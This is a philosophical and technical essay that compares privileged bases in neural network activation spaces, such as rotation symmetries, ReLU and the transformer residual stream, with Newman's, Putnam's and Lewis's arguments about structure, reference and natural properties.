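# Privileged bases and natural structure in neural network representations

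## Activation spaces, bases and symmetries

A privileged basis is a coordinate system for an artificial neural network's internal states that something in the network or its training distinguishes from other possible coordinate systems. The notion comes from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that uses a trained network's numbers to work out what procedure the network carries out. Researchers in this field make claims such as "this neuron detects curves" or "this direction stands for grammatical gender", which presuppose a way of dividing the network's states into parts. Infinitely many such divisions are mathematically possible. If nothing favours one of them, a claim about the structure inside a network may be true of nearly every network, and therefore uninformative about the one being studied. Philosophers faced the same problem in older debates about scientific theories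 and about reference, where David Lewis responded by proposing that some properties are natural and most are gerrymandered. We need a little linear algebra to ask precisely whether facts about a neural network could play the role in interpretability that Lewis wanted naturalness to play in those debates.

### Layers and activation vectors

A neural network turns one list of numbers (the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, say) into another (a score for each possible label), and it does so in layers. A layer multiplies the incoming list $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$, usually adds a fixed list $b$, and passes the result through a nonlinearity $\sigma$, a function that does more than scale and shift:

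$$h = \sigma(Wx + b).$$

Training adjusts the entries of $W$ and $b$ in small steps until the outputs are close to the desired ones. The usual nonlinearities, such as ReLU, act on each number separately.

Each number in $h$ is the activation of one neuron, and the whole list is the activation vector. For a layer of $n$ neurons, this vector is a point in an $n$-dimensional space called the layer's activation space. With two neurons, the space is a plane, where one neuron's activation gives the horizontal position and the other's gives the vertical position.

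Interpretability researchers mostly look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, and they usually look for them as directions in this space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a representation linear if each feature has its own direction and the layer's state is the sum of those directions, each weighted by how strongly its feature is present. The standard example is from word embeddings, which assign a vector to each word. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" gives the vector for "queen". This arithmetic works whether or not the gender direction lies along an axis.

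The axes come from a choice of basis. A basis of an $n$-dimensional space is a set of $n$ vectors such that every point can be written as a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. The weights are the point's coordinates. In the neuron basis, each coordinate is the activation of one neuron, and the computer stores the vector as a list of these activations. Changing the basis changes the coordinates without moving the point.

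A matrix maps one set of coordinates to another. An invertible linear map is a matrix $M$ with an inverse $M^{-1}$, so it loses no information. A rotation is an invertible linear map $O$ that also preserves lengths and angles, so its inverse is its transpose, $O^{-1} = O^{\top}$. (Mathematicians call these maps "orthogonal" and include reflections; interpretability papers tend to call them all "rotations".) A permutation is a rotation that only reorders the coordinates, so with two neurons there are only two permutations, within a continuum of rotations.

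### A network that can be rotated from the inside

The cleanest illustration of the problem leaves the nonlinearity out. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, consider a network of two matrices, $f(x) = W_2 W_1 x$, whose hidden layer has the state $W_1 x$. Multiply that state by any rotation $O$ and let the next matrix absorb the inverse:

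$$W_2 O^{-1}\, O W_1 x = W_2 W_1 x.$$

The output is the same for every input, though the hidden layer now holds different numbers. Take

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad O = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The input $(1, 2)$ produces the hidden state $(5, 0)$ and the output $2 \cdot 5 + 1 \cdot 0 = 10$. The input $(2, -1)$ produces the hidden state $(0, 5)$ and the output 5. This network is easy to interpret because one neuron responds to the pattern $(1, 2)$ but not to $(2, -1)$, and the other neuron does the reverse.

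Now rotate. The new weights are

$$O W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_2 O^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 2.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The input $(1,2)$ now gives the hidden state $(3, 4)$ and the output $0.4 \cdot 3 + 2.2 \cdot 4 = 10$, as before. The input $(2,-1)$ gives $(-4, 3)$ and again the output 5. Both networks compute $4x_1 + 3x_2$ for all inputs, but in the rotated one each neuron is active for both patterns instead of only one. No single coordinate of this hidden layer means anything by itself. Each neuron in either network has a definite activation, but the computation did not require that neuron, rather than some mixture of neurons, to fill any particular role.

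Any invertible $M$, not just a rotation, cancels in the same way, and Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) show in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* that the argument still holds when biases are added. If the shear $M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$ replaces $O$ above, the hidden states for the two inputs become $(5,0)$ and $(5,5)$. The angle between them falls from 90 to 45 degrees, while the outputs remain 10 and 5. The function therefore doesn't determine even how similar two internal states are.

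That matters in practice, because a common way of comparing networks (and brains) is to tabulate the inner products between the states that different inputs evoke. An earlier proof showed that two-layer linear networks can compute the same function with different tables, or different functions with the same table. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) extends much of this result to networks with one nonlinear hidden layer. For example, adding a hidden neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero leaves the output unchanged, but the neuron contributes to every inner product. In the paper's experiments on XOR, the task of reporting whether exactly one of two inputs is on, networks with spare neurons computed exactly the same function and had nearly uncorrelated tables. The paper also proves that,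 under certain conditions, the ambiguity disappears among the networks with the smallest weights, though this helps with an actual network only to the extent that its training favoured small weights.

### Symmetry and privilege

A symmetry is a change to a network's weights or activations that leaves the function it computes unchanged. For weights, Zhao and colleagues write this as $f(g \cdot \theta, x) = f(\theta, x)$ for all $\theta$ and $x$, where $\theta$ is the full set of weights, $g$ is the change and $x$ is the input. They also discuss looser notions, such as changes that preserve only the training loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce), but questions about what a network computes call for the strict one. Every invertible map is a symmetry of the linear network's hidden layer. With an ordinary elementwise nonlinearity between the two matrices, permutations are still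 symmetries, but general rotations are not.

Rotation is a symmetry of a network only if the rotated activations could themselves be the activations of a network of the same design computing the same function. This requires more than being able to write the activations in rotated coordinates, which an analyst can always do, whatever the nonlinearity. The linear network meets the condition. A network with ReLU generally does not, because the operation that acted on each coordinate independently becomes, in the new basis, an awkward operation on many coordinates at once, as Nanda points out in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*. The rotated description is still correct, but it is more awkward than the original, and calling the original basis privileged is an attempt to capture that difference.

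A basis is privileged, then, if something in the network or its training treats it differently from its rotations. Published definitions vary. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) say that a privileged basis occurs when some aspect of the architecture encourages features to align with the basis dimensions. This definition combines a cause with its expected effect, and it seems better to separate them, since the effect may not appear. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah explains by analogy why features might align. Processors have operations that act on bytes, so programmers tend to keep related information within a byte instead of scattering it over memory. Similarly, activation functions act on neurons, so training may favor keeping a feature within a neuron.

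Under this definition, the privileged basis can differ from the neuron basis. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, constructs activation functions that act along other directions, sometimes more of them than the layer has neurons, in which case they are not strictly a basis. Privilege can also come from sources other than activation functions. Bird names initialisation, regularisation and the optimizer (the rule that updates the weights during training) as candidates, and *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) adds evidence that layer normalisation, a rescaling step common in large models, also breaks rotational symmetry. Nanda prefers to think of privilege as a spectrum, noting that the finite precision of computer arithmetic always favours the stored coordinates a little.

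### Privileged, interpretable, shared

The claims that a basis is privileged, that its directions are interpretable, and that it is shared are independent and need different evidence. Directions are interpretable if each one corresponds to a feature a person could recognise, and a basis is shared if separately trained networks arrive at the same one. People often infer that a privileged basis has interpretable directions, and from there that the basis is shared.

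A privileged basis can be hard to interpret. The forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* notes that in 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found individual neurons in vision models no more interpretable than random combinations of neurons, and that Geva and colleagues later counted an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model. Those neurons were in layers with activation functions, where the case for a privileged basis is strongest. According to the toy-model paper by Elhage and colleagues, a privileged basis makes it sensible to ask whether features align with it, but does not guarantee that they do.

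Interpretable directions can also exist where no basis is privileged, and word embeddings are the standard example. Applying a random invertible map to all the word vectors, and its inverse to the weights that follow, gives an identical model, so the axes have no special status. Directions for gender and for singular versus plural can still be found, and Olah observes that one could rotate the space until they became the axes. That basis would be convenient, but the analyst would have chosen it by looking for gender and number. Nanda imagines a related case, in which a standard decomposition of the weights yields an interpretable basis and, after retraining, a completely different interpretable basis. Nanda concludes that a privileged basis must be "interpretable a priori", which seems to conflict with the glossary's own remark that privileged bases need not be interpretable. The sensible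 reading is that we know from the architecture which directions to examine, but have to examine them to learn whether they mean anything.

Brown and colleagues give evidence that a network can have a privileged basis without sharing it with other networks trained for the same task. They took an image classifier with 92% accuracy, applied a random rotation to a layer's values just before the nonlinearity, froze the result and retrained the later layers. The later layers could not undo the rotation, and accuracy fell markedly, so it matters which basis such a network uses. They also trained two networks from different random starting points and matched their neurons using the best permutation. The correlation between matched neurons was far from perfect, and making the networks up to 32 times wider barely changed it. Apparently many bases would work, and each network ends up using one of them.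 Evidence about what the neurons do in one network therefore doesn't establish what they do in other networks trained for that task.

### The transformer and its residual stream

Most of the large models these questions concern are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues describe this vector as the start of a running sum, the residual stream, which every later layer reads from and adds to. Layers come in two kinds. An attention layer contains several attention heads working in parallel. Each head computes how much every token should draw on the tokens before it and copies information from their streams accordingly. An MLP layer works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's stream by a matrix to get a longer vector, typically four times as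 long, applies a nonlinearity to each entry, and multiplies by another matrix to get back to the original length. After the last layer, another matrix turns the stream into a score for every possible next token.

The residual stream itself passes through no elementwise nonlinearity. Layers access it through matrices, so in this respect it is much like the hidden layer of the linear network, and Elhage, Nanda and their co-authors list it as having no privileged basis. They say the same of the small vectors inside an attention head. They list the tokens, the attention patterns and the MLP activations after the nonlinearity as having a privileged basis.

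Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested the rotation on a trained language model. They first replaced its layer normalisation with a version that takes the same form in every rotated basis. They then drew a random rotation and multiplied it, or its transpose, into every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream. The test loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, was about 3.02 nats before the rotation. The rotation changed it only slightly, by much less than retraining from another random seed does. A shear would have changed the loss more, because the normalisation divides each vector by a measure of its length. Lengths and angles therefore matter in this stream, unlike in the linear network, even though no axis is privileged. This result supports the theory of the architecture, which makes it even more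 puzzling that a few stored coordinates of the stream carry enormous values in trained transformers.

### What a choice of coordinates does to a claim

Suppose someone claims that, in the two small networks that both compute $4x_1 + 3x_2$, the hidden layer contains a detector for the pattern $(1,2)$, meaning a coordinate that equals 5 for that input and 0 for the input $(2,-1)$. If "coordinate" means the activation of a neuron, the claim is true of the original network and false of the rotated one. If it means a coordinate in some basis, the claim is true of both. It is also true of every network of this shape whose first matrix is invertible, because an invertible map can carry any two activation vectors that do not lie on one line through the origin to $(5,0)$ and $(0,5)$. Under this second meaning, the claim establishes only that the first matrix does not map the two inputs onto a single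 line through the origin.

This is a weaker version of Newman's objection, which Max Newman raised against Bertrand Russell: if we know only that some relation with a given structure exists on a set, we know nothing about the set except how many members it has. Here only linear changes of coordinates are allowed, which is less freedom than in Newman's case but still enough to make the claim uninformative. Restricting the allowed coordinates would make it informative again, but the restriction has to come from the network, because an interpreter gains nothing by imposing one that makes the network look orderly. Which descriptions of its activation space does a network single out, and would that be enough to make claims about its structure informative?

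## How natural properties answer Newman and Putnam

Philosophers first encountered the problem of empty structural claims when debating what physics can tell us, and later when debating what words refer to. In both debates, the most discussed remedy was to count only some relations, or some groupings of things, as candidates.

### Russell's structuralism and Newman's objection

Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we can learn only the structure of the unperceived world from physics. He reasoned that a person who hears two different notes must have received two different stimuli, so the stimuli that produce a scale of notes must also form a series, ordered by some property that corresponds causally to pitch. We can infer that this property exists and how it orders the stimuli, but not what it is. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, likens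 this knowledge to what a blind man could be told about a picture.

Here, a set $A$ with a relation $R$ has the same structure as a set $B$ with a relation $S$ if we can pair their members one to one so that $R$ holds between two members of $A$ exactly when $S$ holds between their partners. Newman's example is a collection of people. If we draw a dot for each person and a line between the dots of any two who know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the collection, although people are not like dots and acquaintance is not like a line. Someone who knows only the structure knows which members the relation connects, but not what the relation is.

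Russell's thesis is then that some relation $R$ on the set $A$ of events in the world gives $A$ a certain structure $W$. Newman objected that this claim has almost no content. Suppose $W$ is drawn as dots joined by lines, with as many dots as $A$ has members. We can pair the dots with the members in any way and define $R$ to hold between two members whenever a line joins their dots. $R$ then gives $A$ the structure $W$. This argument depends only on how many members $A$ has.

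Four coins are enough to see this. Call them $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and consider the claim that there is a relation that orders these coins in a chain. In standard logic, a relation between coins is simply a set of ordered pairs of coins. There are 16 such pairs, and therefore $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ relations. One of them is

$$\{(a,b),\ (b,c),\ (c,d)\},$$

which puts the coins in a chain from $a$ to $d$. Every other order gives another such relation, so there are $4! = 24$ of them, and there would be 24 for any four things whatever. More symmetrical structures have fewer relations to realise them (three for a ring, four for a star with one coin at the centre), but never none. Compare the claim that the relation "is heavier than the next" orders the coins in a chain. That is false if two of the coins weigh the same. It can be false because it names a relation and then says something about how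 that relation is arranged, and Newman held that only statements of this kind tell us anything important about structure.

Russell conceded the point at once. In a letter of 24 April 1928, he wrote that Newman had shown his statements to be "either false or trivial". He added that he had never really meant that only structure is known. He had assumed that percepts and unperceived events are continuous in space and time, and that the overlapping of events is a relation we can perceive. Landini (2018), who examines the letter in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, thinks Russell conceded less than he seems to. A well-ordering is an ordering in which every non-empty subset has a first member. All well-orderings of a finite set have the same structure, but those of an infinite set can differ. On this reading, Russell thought the objection applied only if the world is finite. The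 reading requires either a "not" that is missing from the typed letter or an unusual construal of the sentence, and even if it is right about Russell, it doesn't answer the objection. The whole numbers can be ordered as 0, 1, 2, ..., or as 1, 2, 3, ... with 0 after all the rest. These well-orderings have different structures, but every countably infinite set has relations of both kinds, so asserting that such a relation exists is as trivial as it was for the coins.

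### Restricting the relations

The obvious response is that sets of ordered pairs are too easy to form, and most of them are not relations in any serious sense. Newman tried to make this response precise. He called a relation fictitious if its only property is that it holds between the things it holds between. An example is the relation that $x$ bears to $y$ when $x$ is $a$ and $y$ is $\alpha$, $\beta$ or $\gamma$. If we exclude fictitious relations, perhaps there isn't always a relation with the structure we want.

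Newman answered that real relations are nearly as easy to produce as fictitious ones. Anyone who knows one structure of the world can use the map of it to name each event. Suppose four events are named $a$, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. The relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets" connects $a$ to each of the others and connects no other pair, so it arranges the events in a star. It is not fictitious, since it has a meaning apart from the list of pairs. A similar method works for any number of events and any structure. The defender must therefore say that the world's structure comes from an important relation and that relations like this one are trivial. But by Russell's own account we know only which events the relations in question connect, so we cannot compare their importance. Importance would have to be one of the basic, unanalysable qualities of the world, which Newman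 thought absurd. Lewis later proposed something fairly close to what Newman dismissed here.

Rudolf Carnap had already run into the difficulty in *Der logische Aufbau der Welt* (1928). He hoped to define all the concepts of science by structural descriptions built on one basic relation between experiences, and then to avoid naming even that relation. But he saw that shuffling the experiences would produce other relations that satisfy the same descriptions. So he admitted only "founded" relations, those that correspond to something we could experience as a natural relation, and he suggested counting foundedness as a basic concept of logic. The restriction excludes the unwanted relations, but it is hard to see why it belongs to logic. Logical concepts such as "and" and "all" still apply in the same way if we shuffle the objects we are talking about. Foundedness can't work like this, because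 it has to distinguish the original relation from the ones produced by shuffling.

The issue returned with structural realism, the view that science is right about the structure of the unobservable world even where it wrongly describes, or doesn't describe, what that world is like. Structural realists often state a theory's structural content by its Ramsey sentence, which is formed by replacing the theoretical terms with variables and adding that something fills their places. Van Fraassen (1997), in *Putnam's Paradox*, gives a small example. "Water consists of hydrogen atoms and oxygen atoms" becomes the claim that there are three properties such that water is composed of things with the first and third and things with the second and third. William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman revived Newman's objection against this approach in the 1980s. If any set of things counts as a property, the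 Ramsey sentence adds to the theory's observable consequences only a claim about how many things there are.

Lewis had earlier wanted to make the stronger claim that exactly one selection of properties fits the pattern, so that the theory defines its own terms. Allowing arbitrary sets as properties makes a theory too easy to satisfy, and van Fraassen points out that it also makes this uniqueness claim false. A consistent theory with an infinite model then has many such selections.

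Philosophers disagree about whether restricting the variables to natural relations saves structural realism or abandons it. Those who think it abandons it can cite Newman, who noted that if we knew anything directly about the nature of the relation, we would know something about the external world that isn't structural. Knowing that a relation is natural seems to be knowledge of that sort. In a 2009 review of the replies to Newman, Peter Ainsworth considered several that privilege some relations over others and found none adequate. Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi also rejected restricting the range of the variables. They preferred to add expressions such as "it is physically necessary that" to the language, so that a theory could express how properties must go together and not only which things happen to have them. Yudell (2010), in *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism*, replies that this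 solution effectively needs the restriction they rejected, and concludes that structural realism may need natural properties.

The charge of giving up the original thesis is serious for a philosopher who holds that we can know only structure, but it matters much less for neural networks, because no one has to hold that view about them. Newman's opponent had to rank relations knowing only what they connect. Someone studying a network can read every weight, see which operation acts on which number, and look up how the optimizer computed each update. They can use this non-structural information to find out whether anything about the network distinguishes some of its directions from the rest.

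### Putnam's permuted referents

Hilary Putnam applied the problem to language. A realist believes that even an ideal theory, one that is consistent, elegant and in agreement with every observation, might be false. Putnam's 1976 argument, which van Fraassen quotes at length, is meant to show that it could not be. Since the theory is consistent and says there are infinitely many things, it has a model (a mathematical structure in which all its sentences are true) with as many objects as the world has. We can match these objects one to one with the pieces of the world, and then take each word of the theory to refer to the pieces that match what it refers to in the model. Under this scheme of reference, the theory is true of the world.

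Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, observes that the argument needs very little logic. Almost any world can satisfy almost any theory, where the exceptions are worlds with too few things in them and theories that are inconsistent. He also credits Newman with having anticipated it. The resemblance is easy to see, since Putnam matches the model to the world just as Newman matched the dots to the events.

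A closely related argument starts from the interpretation we think is right and scrambles it. Suppose the world contains a cat called Felix, a dog called Rex and a teapot, and that Rex chases Felix. Let $\pi$ be the permutation that takes Felix to Rex, Rex to the teapot and the teapot to Felix. Now reinterpret every word by applying $\pi$ to what it used to stand for:

| Expression | Usual interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
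|---|---|---|
| "Felix" | Felix | Rex |
| "Rex" | Rex | the teapot |
| "is a cat" | true of Felix | true of Rex |
| "is a dog" | true of Rex | true of the teapot |
| "chases" | Rex to Felix | the teapot to Rex |

"Felix is a cat" is still true, because "Felix" now refers to Rex and "is a cat" is now true of Rex. "Rex chases Felix" is still true, because "chases" now holds from the teapot to Rex. "Felix is a dog" is still false. If $I(t)$ is what a name $t$ refers to and $I(P)$ is the set of things a predicate $P$ is true of, then the reason is that

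$$I(t) \in I(P) \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \pi(I(t)) \in \pi(I(P)).$$

Sentences with "every" or "some" also keep their truth values, because $\pi$ reaches every object exactly once. The permutation changes both what the names refer to and which objects the predicates apply to, and the two changes cancel, much as the rotation and its inverse did in the linear network.

Sud's *Reference Magnetism Beyond the Predicate* traces permutation arguments to W. V. Quine and John Wallace, before Putnam. These arguments permute what words refer to while keeping every sentence's truth value the same, which shows that truth values don't settle reference. Putnam's 1976 argument about ideal theories concerns truth itself, because it gives a scheme of reference that would make a theory true even if we had thought it false. Both arguments matter in interpretability, since a researcher might have the right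 overall account of a network's behaviour but assign its parts the wrong roles, or might have a wrong account that looks right under a suitable assignment of roles.

### Just more theory

Putnam considered the objection that "cat" refers to cats because cats, and not dogs or teapots, cause us to use the word, and replied that this is just more theory. If we add the sentence "Cats cause our uses of 'cat'" to the rest of what we believe, the permutation reinterprets "cause" along with every other word, and the new sentence is also true under the permuted interpretation. The same reply applies to any other account of reference, since it too consists of sentences.

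Lewis answered that Putnam had misunderstood what a constraint is. Imposing a constraint $C$, causal or otherwise, means requiring the correct interpretation to conform to $C$, rather than to make our theory of $C$ true. The permuted interpretation makes "Cats cause our uses of 'cat'" true by giving "cause" a peculiar meaning, but it still assigns "cat" to things that don't cause our uses of the word. If causation does constrain reference, this interpretation is wrong, however many of our sentences about causation it makes true.

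A sceptic can then ask what gives the words in this answer their reference. Lewis admits that no one who accepts this demand can satisfy it, since each answer invites the same question, but he denies that this makes the original answer false. A person might describe the constraint correctly in words that have definite reference because of that constraint. He thinks Putnam's argument does refute the idea that we fix reference entirely by stipulation. If we did, every constraint would hold only because of something we say or think, which could itself be reinterpreted.

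The reply is convincing as far as it goes, but it shows only that a constraint is possible and doesn't supply one. Lewis preferred to treat causal considerations as part of the descriptions we associate with words. That makes them more theory in Putnam's sense, so he had to look elsewhere for a constraint.

### Eligible referents

Following a suggestion by G. H. Merrill, Lewis argued that the referents themselves help determine what our words mean. There are countless classes of things, and most are miscellaneous. A minority have boundaries that follow objective sameness and difference, and these are more eligible to be what our words mean. In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), he wrote that reference depends partly on what we do and partly on how eligible the referent is, which depends on how natural the property is. This puts gerrymandered candidates at a disadvantage, so a theory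 is not guaranteed to come out true, because the interpretations that would make it true may all be ineligible.

Lewis made eligibility a matter of degree, whereas Merrill had treated it as all or nothing. Lewis ranks the class of silver things above the class of metal things, followed by green things and then grue things, where "grue" is Nelson Goodman's word for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. All of these rank far above the utterly miscellaneous classes. The most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, and other properties are more natural the shorter the chains of definition that connect them to these. It is debatable how natural cats are by this standard, let alone the parts of a neural network. An interpretation is better the more eligible its referents are and the more of our total theory it makes true,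 and the correct interpretation is the one that best balances the two. The terms of this balance are vague, so some indeterminacy remains, which Lewis thought a sensible realist should accept.

Sud shows how this view deals with the scrambled interpretations. A permuted reading of "dog" fits our use of sentences just as well as the ordinary one does, but the class it assigns to the word is less natural than the class of dogs, so it is not what the word means. The view also covers cases where our past use of a word doesn't settle its meaning. Nobody has ever added certain enormous numbers, so our use of "plus" also fits a function that agrees with addition for all the numbers we have tried but gives 5 for the enormous ones. Saul Kripke, in his book on Wittgenstein, used this example to ask what makes it true that we mean addition. On this view, we mean addition because it is the more natural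 function. Naturalness decides between candidates that agree on every observed case, a familiar situation for people who study networks on a finite set of inputs.

But naturalness might not constrain interpretation enough. Logicians have proved that an uncountably infinite domain can be cut down to a countable part in which the same first-order sentences are true. Sud reports an argument by J. Robert G. Williams that uses this result. On the interpretation it considers, "real number" keeps its natural meaning, but "everything" ranges over only the countable part. No predicate has become less natural, yet the interpretation is badly wrong. Sud then argues, from assumptions about how much our language can express, that if only predicates can be more or less natural, even their reference remains radically indeterminate. The proposed remedy is to count meanings for words like "everything" as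 more or less natural too. Likewise, if a network singles out certain directions in activation space but an interpreter remains free to choose how to combine them, the interpreter may be able to use odd combinations to recover what the restriction on directions was meant to exclude.

Putnam called Lewis's elite classes "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". Lewis replied that physicists claim to discover which properties are fundamental, and that someone who treats all classes as equal has trouble explaining what they discover. This is a good defense of treating mass and charge as natural properties, but it gives less support to the further claim that naturalness has anything to do with meaning.

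### Whether Lewis believed it, and whether anyone needs to

Reference magnetism is the view that natural properties attract reference. Philosophers usually credit it to Lewis, but Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, argues that he never held it. Everywhere else in his work, Lewis explains the meaning of sentences by conventions, which rest on what speakers intend and expect of one another. Those conventions apply to whole sentences, and he did not mind if several ways of assigning meanings to words gave the same sentence meanings. Naturalness affects meaning indirectly, by helping to fix what people believe and want. Someone who orders mushroom soup behaves just as she would if she wanted soup that turns into a kangaroo when nobody is looking and believed that ordering mushroom soup was the way to get it. Lewis excluded such interpretations partly because their contents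 are unnatural. Schwarz suspects that ordinary assumptions about what people tend to want would exclude most of them anyway.

There is textual evidence both for and against the claim that Lewis himself believed in reference magnetism. In "Putnam's Paradox", he warns that he is accepting Putnam's focus on language for the sake of argument and would rather start from thought. Against Schwarz, Frederique Janssen-Lauret and Fraser Macbride have cited Lewis's letters, including one from 2001 in which Lewis says that fairly determinate content requires reference magnetism. Schwarz replies in *Lewis on magnetism* that the letters are compatible with an indirect role for naturalness. He thinks the strongest evidence against his own interpretation is a footnote in which Lewis writes that some things are by their nature more eligible than others to be referents, and win by default when we do nothing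 to favour their rivals. That is hard to read as a view adopted only for the sake of argument. Still, Schwarz's account explains the warning, and it fits better with the theory of convention that Lewis defended for decades. The historical question is open, but it doesn't affect how well the argument against Putnam works.

Van Fraassen objects more fundamentally that there was no paradox to solve. He argues that a speaker of English cannot make sense of the worry that "cat" might fail to refer to cats. He calls "'Cat' denotes cats" a pragmatic tautology. It could have been false, because English might have developed differently, but no one who uses the word can coherently deny it. So we can reject the permuted interpretation without any metaphysics, because it assigns "cat" to a dog, and "cat" denotes cats. Putnam's argument seemed threatening only because Putnam treated our own language as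 uninterpreted symbols that still needed an interpretation.

Van Fraassen says that this does not help anthropologists who have only recordings of an unknown language. They don't yet understand the words, so they cannot appeal to their own understanding of them, and the evidence may fit many translations. Anyone interpreting a neural network is in the same position. The hidden state $(3,4)$ is not an expression in our language, so no pragmatic tautology settles what it represents. Even if van Fraassen has dissolved Putnam's paradox about our own words, the indeterminacy remains for networks.

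The comparison is also encouraging, because the anthropologists can describe their problem in their own language, and so can we. When a researcher says that ReLU acts separately on each neuron, "ReLU" and "neuron" already have a definite meaning in English and in the program that runs the network, and nobody is proposing to reinterpret them. We therefore avoid the regress that Lewis could not stop, in which every constraint needs another to give its words a meaning. We still have to find facts about the network that favour some interpretations over others.

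### Four requirements

Such facts must meet four requirements, which follow from the arguments above. We will use these requirements to judge each proposed source of privilege in a network. We drew up this list ourselves, and Lewis might well have rejected parts of it.

*Independence* requires that a constraint hold because of facts about the network, not because an interpreter stipulates it. This is Lewis's distinction between conforming to $C$ and accepting a theory of $C$. If someone rotates a space of word vectors until gender lies along an axis, that axis is special only because that person chose it. Van Fraassen points out that no one can choose a north pole on a perfectly symmetrical sphere, because nothing distinguishes one point from another, even though infinitely many mathematical functions would assign coordinates to it. We can choose one on the Earth because we can identify a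 spot there independently. If we consider only the function a linear network computes, its hidden layer is like the symmetrical sphere, and any axes in it are ones we stipulated. A constraint can still be independent if it results from human choices about how to build the network. People choose the architecture and the optimizer, but it is then a fact about the network that it has that architecture and was trained with that optimizer.

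*Selectivity* requires the constraint to exclude enough candidates that a structural claim can be false. Newman stated a condition of this kind. If the relation behind the world's structure belongs to a favoured class, it must not be provable by logic alone that, for any structure, some other relation in the class would produce it. He added that we would also need evidence that there are structures no relation in the class produces. The restriction to real relations failed because names and alphabets were enough to generate any structure. If we admit only "heavier than", "older than" and "more valuable than" for the coins, at most three of the 65,536 relations are available, and the claim that one of them puts the coins in a strict order from first to last is false if each of the three has a tie. Selectivity need not leave only one candidate. If a layer of $n$ neurons privileges its neuron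 basis, there are still $n!$ orders in which to list the neurons, but the order does not affect whether some neuron is active for $(1,2)$ and inactive for $(2,-1)$.

*Stability* requires that a constraint pick out the same things after changes that should not matter. Newman's alphabetical relation lacks it. If we swap the names $a$ and $\alpha$, "denoted by letters of different alphabets" connects a different event to the other three, although the events have not changed. Van Fraassen makes a related complaint about Lewis's method of defining theoretical terms, under which adding a postulate to a theory changes the definitions of existing terms, even if the postulate contains no new vocabulary. For networks, the obvious test is to train again from a different random seed. How much stability to demand depends on the claim. If the claim is about how one trained network works, its directions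 must survive a change of test inputs or of the settings of the method that found them, and if it is about how networks of that kind represent edges or grammatical number, the directions must also reappear in other networks.

*Relevance* requires the constraint to pick out something that the computation uses or that contents attach to. This requirement addresses an objection from Schwarz. If someone simply declares that the correct meanings are the most natural ones, Schwarz asks why they aren't the second most natural, or the least. An objective ranking of candidates doesn't explain why anything should mean the top-ranked one. Schwarz also imagines introducing the word "poiu" for anything that is either the number 7 or a member of the Bush administration. If natural classes attract reference, the word might mean only the members of the administration without anyone knowing it, and that meaning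 would be useless for explaining how people communicate with the word. In a neural network, the order in which a computer stores a layer's neurons lacks relevance. It is objective and selects a single ordering, but permuting the neurons is a symmetry, so nothing in the computation depends on which neuron comes first.

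## Elementwise nonlinearities and the neuron basis

If we add ReLU to the hidden layer of the two small networks that both computed $4x_1 + 3x_2$, they no longer compute the same function. ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The original network's hidden states for its two inputs are $(5,0)$ and $(0,5)$. ReLU changes neither, so the outputs are still 10 and 5. The rotated network's hidden states are $(3,4)$ and $(-4,3)$. ReLU turns $(-4,3)$ into $(0,3)$, so the output for that input becomes $2.2 \cdot 3 = 6.6$ instead of 5. The next matrix can't undo the rotation here because ReLU doesn't preserve it.

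### Which matrices pass through a nonlinearity

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, work out exactly which matrices do get through. They define the intertwiner group of a nonlinearity $\sigma$ as the set of invertible matrices $A$ for which some invertible matrix $B$ satisfies

$$\sigma(Ax) = B\,\sigma(x) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

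Applying $A$ before the nonlinearity then has the same effect as applying $B$ after it, and the next layer can absorb the inverse of $B$:

$$W_2 B^{-1}\,\sigma\big(A(W_1x + b)\big) = W_2 B^{-1} B\,\sigma(W_1x + b) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1x + b).$$

So every matrix in the group is a symmetry of the layer.

A rotation by 45 degrees is not in ReLU's group, and three points are enough to show it:

| $x$ | $x$ after the rotation | after ReLU |
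|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ | $(0.71,\ 0.71)$ | $(0.71,\ 0.71)$ |
| $(0,1)$ | $(-0.71,\ 0.71)$ | $(0,\ 0.71)$ |
| $(1,1)$ | $(0,\ 1.41)$ | $(0,\ 1.41)$ |

ReLU leaves the three original points unchanged, so $B$ would have to map each point in the left column to the corresponding point in the right column. But $(1,1)$ is the sum of $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so any matrix that maps those two correctly must send $(1,1)$ to $(0.71,\ 1.41)$. The right column has $(0,\ 1.41)$ instead, so no $B$ works for all three points.

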